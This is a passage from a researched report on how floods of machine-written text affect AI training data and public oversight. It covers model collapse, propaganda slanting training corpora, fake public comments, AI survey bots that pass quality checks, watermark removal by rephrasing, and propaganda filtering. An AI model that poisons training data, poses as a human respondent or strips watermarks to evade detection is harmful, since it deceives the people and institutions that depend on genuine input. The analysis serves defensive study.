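| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 110 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | about 1,100 |

The last column uses a result given in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The average number of rounds is proportional to D × H, where D is the number of documents per round and H is the entropy of the original mix, the measure of variety used earlier for DC Weekly's topics. With two accounts, the average is about 2 × D × H. The more common account usually survives, because an account's chance of being the only one left equals its original share.

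Keeping the original documents prevents permanent loss. Suppose each new batch of 100 joins a growing pool, and the model learns from the whole pool. If the first batch omits the workers' account, one document in the pool still contains it, and the next batch may include it. The chance that nine batches all omit it is about 6%, and even then the original document is still there. If each batch replaces the last, the account has a more than 80% chance of being permanently lost after nine rounds.

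Real models don't copy proportions this faithfully. Developers often set a model's temperature, which controls how readily it picks less likely words, below 1. If a single choice decides which account the model gives, an account with probability p gets this share of the output at temperature T:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, the workers' account falls from 1% to 0.01% in one round. Larger samples don't prevent this drop, because sampling at that temperature systematically over-represents the common account.

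### Replacing data or keeping it

The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The researchers further trained OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text, then had it write a continuation for every passage in the dataset. The next model was trained on those continuations, and so on. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well and sometimes wrote things that the first model would never have produced.

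When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. In their main experiment, they probably made the damage worse by discarding all the original text and by generating new text with beam search, a method that looks for the likeliest continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that older text stays on the web when people train new models. They tested both replacing the training data in each round and adding to it. Replacing it made small language models worse in every round, while adding to it left them as good as before or slightly better.

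They also worked out the error exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If c is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is:

- replacing: c × n
- accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65c

After ten rounds, that is 10c compared with 1.55c. Accumulating works because the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its random errors are diluted tenfold and add only a hundredth as much to the squared error.

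This result is reassuring about average error but less so about rare material. In a test with celebrity face photographs, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The language models had at most 125 million parameters and learned from children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" text in that test came from a machine. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating synthetic data still produces a worse model than training on real data alone.

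*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found, more pessimistically, that when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even 1%, error eventually stops falling no matter how much more data developers add. With plenty of data, the remaining error is proportional to p², where p is the synthetic share. At 1%, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with entirely synthetic data, so "collapse" is a strong word for the effect at that share.

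The two results are compatible. In Gerstgrasser's calculation, each round adds new random errors, which partly cancel out, while Dohmatob's synthetic data is wrong in the same way throughout. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, whoever wrote it. Propaganda would qualify, so their result may be more relevant to flooding than to ordinary machine-written text.

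Much of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser's team, which included Schaeffer, thought the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

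Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that disastrous collapse is unlikely under realistic conditions. By the D × H formula, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But the researchers expect models to lose some rare material, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Losing rare material is the part of the problem that matters most for information a government wants to hide.

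### Results from 2026

Most earlier theory assumed either that no new human-written text arrives after the first round or that developers can tell human-written text from machine-written text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, dropped both assumptions. Their model estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool of real and generated data, without knowing which is which. Its estimates eventually become accurate as long as a fixed share, however small, of each new batch is real.

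The error can take a long time to shrink, depending on how much of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the error shrinks about as fast as it would with only real data, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data. If 90% is generated, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. AI text is on about a quarter of crawlable pages, so the web as a whole still seems to be below the one-half threshold. However, the result is for a bell curve, which has no minority accounts to lose, so it is better evidence about overall accuracy than about variety.

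Counting how often a subject comes up may not reveal what has gone missing. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on small sets of clothing pictures, some of them generated and deliberately distorted. By the end, software still identified more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, models might mention a minority account of an event as often as before while leaving out its most distinctive evidence, though nobody has shown this for political text.

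### Machine-written text that developers want

While researchers argued about collapse, developers were producing large amounts of synthetic training data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which the company that prepared the data generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rephrasing web pages.

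Rephrasing differs from the experiments that cause collapse because the model starts from an existing document. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how small models can turn web pages into formats such as questions and answers without having to supply the knowledge themselves. In the factory fire example, the model could reword a page containing the workers' account without having learned the account beforehand, but only if that page had passed the filters.

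Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models to compare the approaches in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Models trained on mixtures containing textbooks that a model had written from scratch showed signs of collapse, which supports the idea that starting from existing documents helps.

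Some developers go further and train models only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model did much better on tests when trained on this corpus than when trained on web data. But *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that original web text was still essential for common sense and linguistic variety. A model can lose unusual opinions or ways of writing and still do well on tests, because most tests don't measure them.

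Filtering can cause losses too. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically that a filter which keeps only the samples closest to a chosen target reduces variety, even if developers keep all their old data. A filter that selects for polished prose might discard a witness's clumsy account of a fire and keep a press release about it.

Graf's team found that rephrasing also leaves most propaganda claims in place. Building a corpus from a small collection makes each source more important, because a false claim in one of 50,000 articles could appear in many rewritten versions.

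### When someone supplies the slant

The workers' account disappeared by accident. A slant that a government deliberately puts into the data is less likely to disappear this way, because it is common from the start. In the resampling example, an account's share stays the same on average from one round to the next. Large samples therefore preserve a slant as well as they preserve a minority view.

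How long a slant lasts depends on how much new text comes from models. In the earlier example of censorship and flooding, a government raised the share of favourable documents from 10% to 53%. Suppose it then stops, and people go back to writing 10% favourable text. If each new corpus contains only new text, and models trained on the previous corpus write a share a of it, the excess after t rounds is:

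43 × aᵗ percentage points

If models write a quarter of the text, the excess falls to 11 points after one round and 3 after two. If they write 90% of it, the excess is still 35 points after two rounds. These numbers assume that developers discard the old text. Keeping the old text is the usual remedy for model collapse and would protect rare accounts, but it would also keep the government's flood of text, so it wouldn't remove the slant.

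The formula assumes that models pass a slant on at the same strength. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when models learn from their own output. They gave models traits such as cynicism about people or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. In the version most like pretraining, where models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. It usually stayed about the same or faded. When it grew, the text tended to become repetitive or incoherent, which a developer would probably notice.

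The exception was a form of post-training in which a model learns to prefer certain answers. Traits reliably grew when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this.

Other studies found that bias grew more. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which political bias increased over several rounds in GPT-2, a much older model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models on successive rounds of synthetic text, then tested how well they could identify people's occupations from biographies. The gap between results for men and women was about 11 to 13 points for models trained on human-written text, but reached 15 to 20 in some of the synthetic conditions. The gap usually grew before scores on a general knowledge test fell much, so a developer who watched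 only those scores would have missed it.

A flooder only needs the slant to last, even if it doesn't grow. The Nature studies suggest that state media already affects some models' answers in Chinese, and that people ask chatbots for essays and other writing they might publish. Crawlers would then collect any of that writing that people put online.

The last step, in which a later model learns the slant from those pages, is still conjecture. Researchers could start by checking whether machine-written pages about Chinese politics are more favourable to the government than human-written ones. They could then train two models, one with the machine-written pages and one without, and compare their answers.

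### An encyclopedia written by a chatbot

Grokipedia comes closest to a working example of the loop. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that Grok, the company's language model, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations.

Press reports based on individual Grokipedia articles found a slant towards Musk's own views, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). That study compared Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's and found that the two shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, but Grokipedia used a smaller share of reliable sources and a larger share of unreliable ones. Some of the reliability ratings came from Wikipedia's own editors, which favors Wikipedia in the comparison. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports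 that Grokipedia rewrites articles more often when the subject is controversial, which is where a slant would matter most. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details online.

Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. A Lawfare article quoted in Techdirt's *grokipedia* found that the site had stopped processing suggestions in April 2026, and that even a well-sourced update about SpaceX's stock market listing was stuck in the queue. Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that the reviews later resumed. During such a pause, mistakes stay online and can reach other models.

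Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, so text written by one model does reach the answers of others, though on a fairly small scale. The trade site Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a company that analyses web searches, counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about one for every 70. The count doesn't show whether the answers citing Grokipedia repeated a slant, because an AI system might cite it for a neutral fact such as the height of a mountain.

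The citations don't show that Grokipedia has changed any model's weights either, but it could. Grokipedia's site map had 5.9 million pages, according to the Lawfare article, and training-data quality filters would probably keep many of them.

### Small languages

The same number of documents has a much larger effect in a small language. Suppose a network of websites adds 5,000 machine-translated articles on a subject. They would make up 0.05% of the total in a language that already has 10 million documents on the subject, but a third in a language that has only 10,000.

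Machine translation was already filling the web in some small languages before chatbots became popular. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 90 languages and concluded that a large part of the text in the smaller ones was probably machine-translated, much of it from low-quality English pages. The study identified this text by looking for sentences that appeared in many languages. Its estimate may be too high because its pages came from Common Crawl, which finds new pages by following links, and many pages link to their own translations.

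ParaCrawl's developers, who collect translated text, told the researchers that in small languages, most of what they gathered disappeared once they applied simple rules to remove the output of common translation plug-ins. This is encouraging for filtering, but it also shows how little human translation was left. The study doesn't cover languages that translation software didn't support, where machine-translated pages were presumably rare.

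Translated pages don't necessarily help the government of the country where people speak the language. Pages translated from English bring in outside views, much as chatbots often gave American vaccination ages when people asked in other languages. The Pravda network's pages bring in the Kremlin's views. In either case, the language's speakers wrote little of the text that models use to learn it.

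Even text written by people can be unrepresentative. *Low-resource Machine Translation* (Merx, Correia and colleagues, 2024) studied 100,000 requests to a translation service for Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Many users were students, and most requests were for translation into Tetun, on subjects such as science, health and daily life. The existing collections of Tetun text consisted mainly of news about government and social issues, so a model trained on them would learn much more about government than about medicine. If users then published their translations, machine-written Tetun would fill many of the gaps.

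Some developers now fill such gaps deliberately. The data for Trinity Large included about 1 trillion synthetic tokens in multiple languages. This could improve models for people they have served badly, but checking the text is harder in a language with few reliable documents to compare it with. The study of selection bias warns that a filter with few examples of good text may accept only what resembles them, and so speed up the loss of rare material.

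## What does flooding do to oversight by the public?

Flooding makes public input poor evidence of what people want. Officials, legislators, journalists and researchers learn about public opinion partly from comments, letters and surveys. They can't check most of these, so they often treat a large response as a sign of strong feeling. That was reasonable when each letter took somebody a few minutes to write, but it isn't if one person can send a million.

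Checking also takes time. An agency that spends five minutes on each of 20,000 emails needs about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work for one employee. There is good evidence that people have flooded public consultations with fake input, but much less evidence that this has changed any decisions.

### Eighteen million fake comments

US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the main sources:

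| Source | Comments | Position on the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired by Broadband for America, an industry group | 8.5 million | For |
| A 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Against |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against |
| Everyone else (apparently genuine) | about 4 million | Mixed |

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. The companies it hired were supposed to find supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards, but they instead made up comments and signed them with real people's names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. The 19-year-old, a college student, used software to send comments under fake names.

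Slightly more of the fake comments opposed the repeal than supported it, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. According to internal documents, the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". This suggests that its organisers thought the chairman already favoured repeal and wanted to make the decision easier to defend.

The size of such floods may have some influence on agencies, though in theory it shouldn't. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, only the substance of the arguments. But Judge-Lord, a political scientist who studied mass comment campaigns, found that agencies were more likely to address a concern about fairness between groups when more people raised it.

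Agencies were receiving more public comments long before chatbots. Marcum and Paine counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A small number of controversial proposals attract most of them. Many are form letters, which an advocacy group writes and its supporters sign. Signing a form letter takes little effort, but each one still represents a person who agreed to send it, unlike most of the FCC comments.

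In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had caught the FCC campaigns because the campaigns were crude. They expected AI to produce fake comments that looked genuine.

### Raising the count without writing anything

In July 2026 reporters wrote that a proposal to give political appointees more power over research grants had drawn nearly half a million comments. McKenzie (2026), for example, reported 496,769, a figure from a counter on regulations.gov that anyone could raise.

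Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that people who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site removed the field in September but didn't correct the old totals. The grants proposal still shows 496,606 comments received, although only 164,654 are posted.

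Other people may have used the same trick. A maintenance order for a single aircraft model shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated the number received, but they can't think of another explanation. Some gaps have innocent causes; the Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. In a random sample of 300 proposals, the received and posted totals matched closely for most proposals.

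The reports about the grants proposal exaggerated the number of comments but were probably right that most opposed it. An analysis in Tech Policy Press sorted about 51,000 of the comments and found that 94% opposed the proposal. Only about one in eight of the opposing comments came from form-letter campaigns, compared with nearly nine in ten of the supporting ones. The inflated total could still have harmed the real opponents, because it gave officials a reason to doubt the whole response.

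### The emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California considered rules that would have added fees to gas heaters and encouraged people to buy electric ones. Its board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails against these rules. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

A consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns, to generate the emails. One email thanked the agency's chief executive for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent the emails, and three knew nothing about them.

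Those five replies show that some of the emails were probably fake, but not how many. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. And the sample may not be random, since people who discover that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply. If all 172 had answered, the estimate would have been accurate to within about seven or eight percentage points.

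It isn't clear that anyone used AI. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the comments to AI in its headline but describes AI's role as unknown in its text. CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, the campaign could have produced 20,000 emails with only about 4% of them agreeing to take part, which is believable without fraud.

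The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people also said they had never sent the comments that appeared under their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that California legislators asked for an investigation of the Southern California campaign. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that local officials in several parts of the United States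 have also received seemingly fake messages against renewable energy. These cases mostly involve the use of people's names without their consent, as in 2017. The evidence that AI wrote the text is weaker.

AI can also multiply genuine opinions. Planning Magazine describes a British service that automatically sends a person's objection to every housing project under review. A planning officer can no longer assume that the objector has looked at the plans.

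### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by a language model. They sent about 32,000 emails on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education. Student assistants wrote half, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other half using some of the students' letters as examples, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

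Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Kreps and Kriner report for Brookings that they found no difference in response rates on three of the six issues. If GPT-3 wrote half of the emails, legislators' offices answered roughly 2,500 of its emails.

Newer models would presumably do at least as well, since GPT-3 is very old. However, the students wrote their letters for the experiment, so these weren't ordinary mail from constituents either. The experiment therefore shows that legislators treated two kinds of artificial letter much alike, but not whether machine-written letters crowd out genuine ones or whether a legislator who replies is more likely to change a vote.

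### Opinion surveys

Surveys should be harder to flood than a public inbox because pollsters usually control who can answer, but many online surveys rely on panels of volunteers who sign up and receive a small payment for each survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test whether it could pass as one of these volunteers. It passed 99.8% of the quality checks, including logic puzzles, tests of whether respondents follow instructions, and questions designed to catch machines.

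It takes far fewer fake responses to sway a survey than a public consultation. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds that 490 support a proposal and 510 oppose it. Adding 21 fake supporters would reverse the majority if the pollster counted them with the rest, whereas 21 fake comments would have made no difference to the FCC's consultation.

Westwood showed what an AI respondent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two later articles overstate the threat and confuse several different risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey volunteers, and another used to advise it.

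Another study with authors from Prolific found that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an outside researcher who studies survey fraud called the analysis rigorous. People have also been cheating on surveys for years. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social media groups, found by the researcher Litman, where people trade worker accounts and tips for getting into surveys. Many answers that looked automated came from people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

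The two sides may disagree less than it seems. AI respondents could be rare today and still become common soon, because software can answer surveys more cheaply than people can.

### More papers than moderators can read

Scientists often post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before other researchers have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, and almost doubled again by September 2026, to 40,363. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the papers submitted that month generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

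AI tools help scientists write papers faster, and many of these papers are presumably good. But arXiv also reports more narrow papers with little in them, and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

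On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It called the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more after adjusting for October's extra day. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. The limit also can't do much about an increase in the number of people who each submit one or two papers.

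Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' spare time now determines how much science enters the archive. A researcher who uses AI to run good experiments quickly has to wait just as long as one who uses it to write filler. The limit does hold back some of the most productive scientists, but without it, slow moderation delays everyone, including people who submit one careful paper a year.

### Calling real evidence fake

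A flood of fakes can help people dismiss real evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that fakes are common, a politician caught in a scandal can more plausibly claim that the evidence is fake.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about real scandals, and some then saw an invented statement in which the politician made that claim. The statement raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. It worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

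The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI-generated video became common, so video may offer less protection now. The results show that falsely claiming something is fake can work. But the researchers varied what the politician claimed, not how many fakes the participants had seen, so it is still only an inference that flooding makes the tactic work better.

A regulator that wants to ignore thousands of objections can use the same excuse and point to the fake ones among them. In Southern California, at least two of the five people who replied had really sent their emails, and an agency that threw out the whole batch would have ignored them.

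### Oversight of AI

People who want to hold AI companies to account depend on the same channels. They read research and incident reports, follow press investigations, respond to consultations and vote.

The clearest damage so far is to research. In November 2025 SocArXiv, an archive for social science, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months, partly to relieve its moderators. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the archive turned away papers that tested AI models, among others. It still considered some studies of AI's effects on society. Researchers could publish elsewhere, so the pause delayed or moved their work but did not suppress it. Still, the flood of papers interrupted research on AI, which had helped cause the flood. By Avasthi's account, the number of papers in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, so a paper reporting a serious fault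 in a model now competes with many more papers for readers' attention.

Public debate about AI is also a target, since OpenAI caught accounts probably run from China writing comments about data centres. There is no comparable evidence about incident reports, but a flood of them could make the serious ones easier to miss. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports a month, ten of them serious, and has time to investigate 50. If it picks at random, it will investigate five serious ones a month on average. If someone sends it another 900 trivial or invented reports a month, that average falls to one every two months. A regulator that sorted the reports first would do better, unless the fakes looked serious.

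An AI company could hide a worrying test result without making anything up, by reporting it in one paragraph of a very long safety document. Gans's model of politicians who publish a lot of shallow information suggests why a company might want to do this, although nobody has tested the model on AI companies.

Reporters have particular difficulty with chatbots because the same question can produce different answers. If a newspaper publishes a harmful answer and readers can't reproduce it, the company can suggest that the screenshot is fake or that the user manipulated the model. Since this might well be true in some cases, it would be a believable excuse even when it was false.

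### When the checkers share a source

People increasingly use one AI system to check another, or to check something they have read. This works badly if both systems learned from the same flooded text or find the same pages when they search.

Suppose several chatbots each get 10% of factual claims wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will rarely all be wrong together. But suppose that for a share c of claims, flooded text misleads every chatbot, and that otherwise each is wrong independently with probability d. The chance that all k chatbots are wrong about a claim is:

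P = c + (1 − c) × dᵏ

The second part of the formula shrinks quickly as k grows, but c stays the same however many chatbots someone asks.

| Chatbots asked | All wrong, independent mistakes | All wrong, if flooded text causes half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Asking three chatbots instead of one makes it a hundred times less likely that every answer is wrong if their mistakes are independent, but only halves that risk if their mistakes are partly shared. A user who sees three systems from different companies agree cannot tell which is the case.

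Evidence supports some of this. Many developers start from Common Crawl, and models from different companies could complete the same phrases from Chinese state media. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, different chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts. But nobody has measured what fraction of mistakes comes from shared training text, so the 5% in the table is only an illustration.

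Developers face a similar problem because they often use one model to score another's answers, both in tests and during post-training. If both models have learned the same false claim, the scoring model will mark the false answer as correct, and post-training may then reinforce the claim. This follows from how the method works, but researchers have not yet shown that it has happened with propaganda.

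The Nature studies of state media also offer some reassurance about AI judges, which reached much the same results as human raters. However, the AI judges only had to decide which of two answers was more favourable to a government, and a judge can do that without knowing which answer is true.

### Using AI to read public input

AI can also help officials deal with a flood of comments. Software can group identical letters, sort comments by topic and pick out those that mention a particular problem. It can also extract the sender's organisation, detect whether a comment supports a proposal, and summarise what environmental groups think about it. Erickson (2026) studied how officials who handle public comments use such tools. One official was wary of relying on summaries and used AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find where the letters discuss a subject.

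That caution makes sense for American rulemaking. A summary tends to cover the most common themes, which are the easiest thing for a campaign to manufacture. The comment an agency most needs to read may come from one engineer who has found a mistake in its calculations. A list of the five main themes would probably leave that comment out, but an index can help staff find it.

In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials had. This is encouraging, though the government was assessing its own product. The trial also used ordinary responses, so it did not test whether the tool could cope with a deliberate flood.

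None of these tools can easily identify who wrote a comment. Grouping identical text would catch a form letter, but not one that a model had reworded 20,000 times. It also would not have settled the dispute in Southern California, where the main question was whether the people named had agreed to send the emails.

Legislators can also use AI to answer letters. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared form replies with personalised replies written partly or entirely by a model. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* concludes from their experiments that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal. Faster replies free up staff time, but they don't help legislators tell which letters came from constituents.

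Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies wrote with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, is studying how they process public comments, including with AI, according to the blog Notice & Comment. In October 2026, the Conference asked for public comments on the subject.

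## What can be done, and what does it cost?

Limiting posts and removing duplicates are cheap and don't require anyone to decide what is true, but they mainly stop crude floods. Excluding particular sites or subjects from training data can remove more propaganda, but it also removes genuine text and gives whoever chooses them some of a censor's power. Independent reporting is the best remedy for subjects that only propagandists cover, but it costs the most.

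### Limits on posting

A website can limit how often each account posts, as arXiv did with papers, or accept comments only from people with accounts. Graf and colleagues recommend both, along with moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Since many comment sections run on a few platforms such as WordPress, changing the default settings on those platforms could protect a lot of sites at once.

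Accounts are easy to buy, however, as the 2011 attack on Russian protesters showed. A site could allow only one account per person by checking identity documents, or by accepting a digital credential that proves the holder is a unique person without revealing a name. That would have made it much harder for a single student to send the FCC 7.7 million comments. But it wouldn't have stopped the propaganda workers in Zhanggong, who were real people. A government that issues the documents could also issue extra ones to its own staff. And checking documents puts critics who need to post anonymously at risk.

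### Watermarks and labels for AI text

A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and it normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

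Suppose a passage has 100 places where either of two words would do, and the model always uses the one the key picks. Someone writing without the key would match about 50 of the picks and almost never more than 65. If a propagandist chooses again at random in 50 of the places, about 75 words still match, far too many for chance. If they do so in 90 places, only about 55 match, and the watermark is no longer detectable. Real systems are more complicated but have the same weakness. Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that rephrasing the text with a model that doesn't watermark its output would remove the watermark, though it might make the writing worse.

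Watermarking costs almost nothing to run. When Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers, users rated them about as highly as the others. But watermarking doesn't work well on short or very factual texts. The EU's voluntary code for AI companies sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). The comments that Graf's team planted were much shorter than that on average.

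Each company has its own watermark key, so a developer can detect text from its own models but needs other companies' help to detect text from theirs. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (European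 Commission, 2026). DeepSeek and xAI were not on the list, but the law applies to companies that offer their systems in the EU whether or not they sign.

Publishers have a separate duty to put visible labels on AI text that informs people about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if someone reviews the text and takes legal responsibility for it, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. An influence operation could therefore avoid the label by appointing an editor to do this, and a covert one would probably ignore the law. Readers might then assume that a person wrote the unlabeled text.

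A watermark also doesn't show whether a text is propaganda. When Claude translates an article, the translation carries the watermark, so a developer who removed all watermarked text from a corpus would lose an exiled journalist's translated reporting but keep the articles that Chinese officials wrote without AI.

### A model that left out Russian propaganda

A developer can exclude known propaganda from the training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. They know of no earlier model whose developers filtered out state propaganda this way.

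They first excluded the Pravda network and websites that the EU or national regulators had restricted. They call this a legal obligation. EU sanctions forbid companies to broadcast or distribute certain Russian outlets' content in the EU, but training a model on the text may not count as distribution.

The developers still found a lot of pro-war and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. They used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

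They have a serious reason for treating Russian differently. Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, so Russian text on the subject doesn't reflect what people would write if they were free to. But a filter that works by topic removes criticism of the government as well as support for it. If 900 of 1,000 documents on a subject favour the government and the filter removes 90% of each kind, 90 of the remaining 100 still favour it.

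The model may then rely more on what it learned about the war in other languages, which could improve its answers. But with so little Russian text left on the subject, each piece of propaganda that gets through the filter may have more influence. The developers acknowledge that the filter may also have removed forum discussions and other ordinary public debate.

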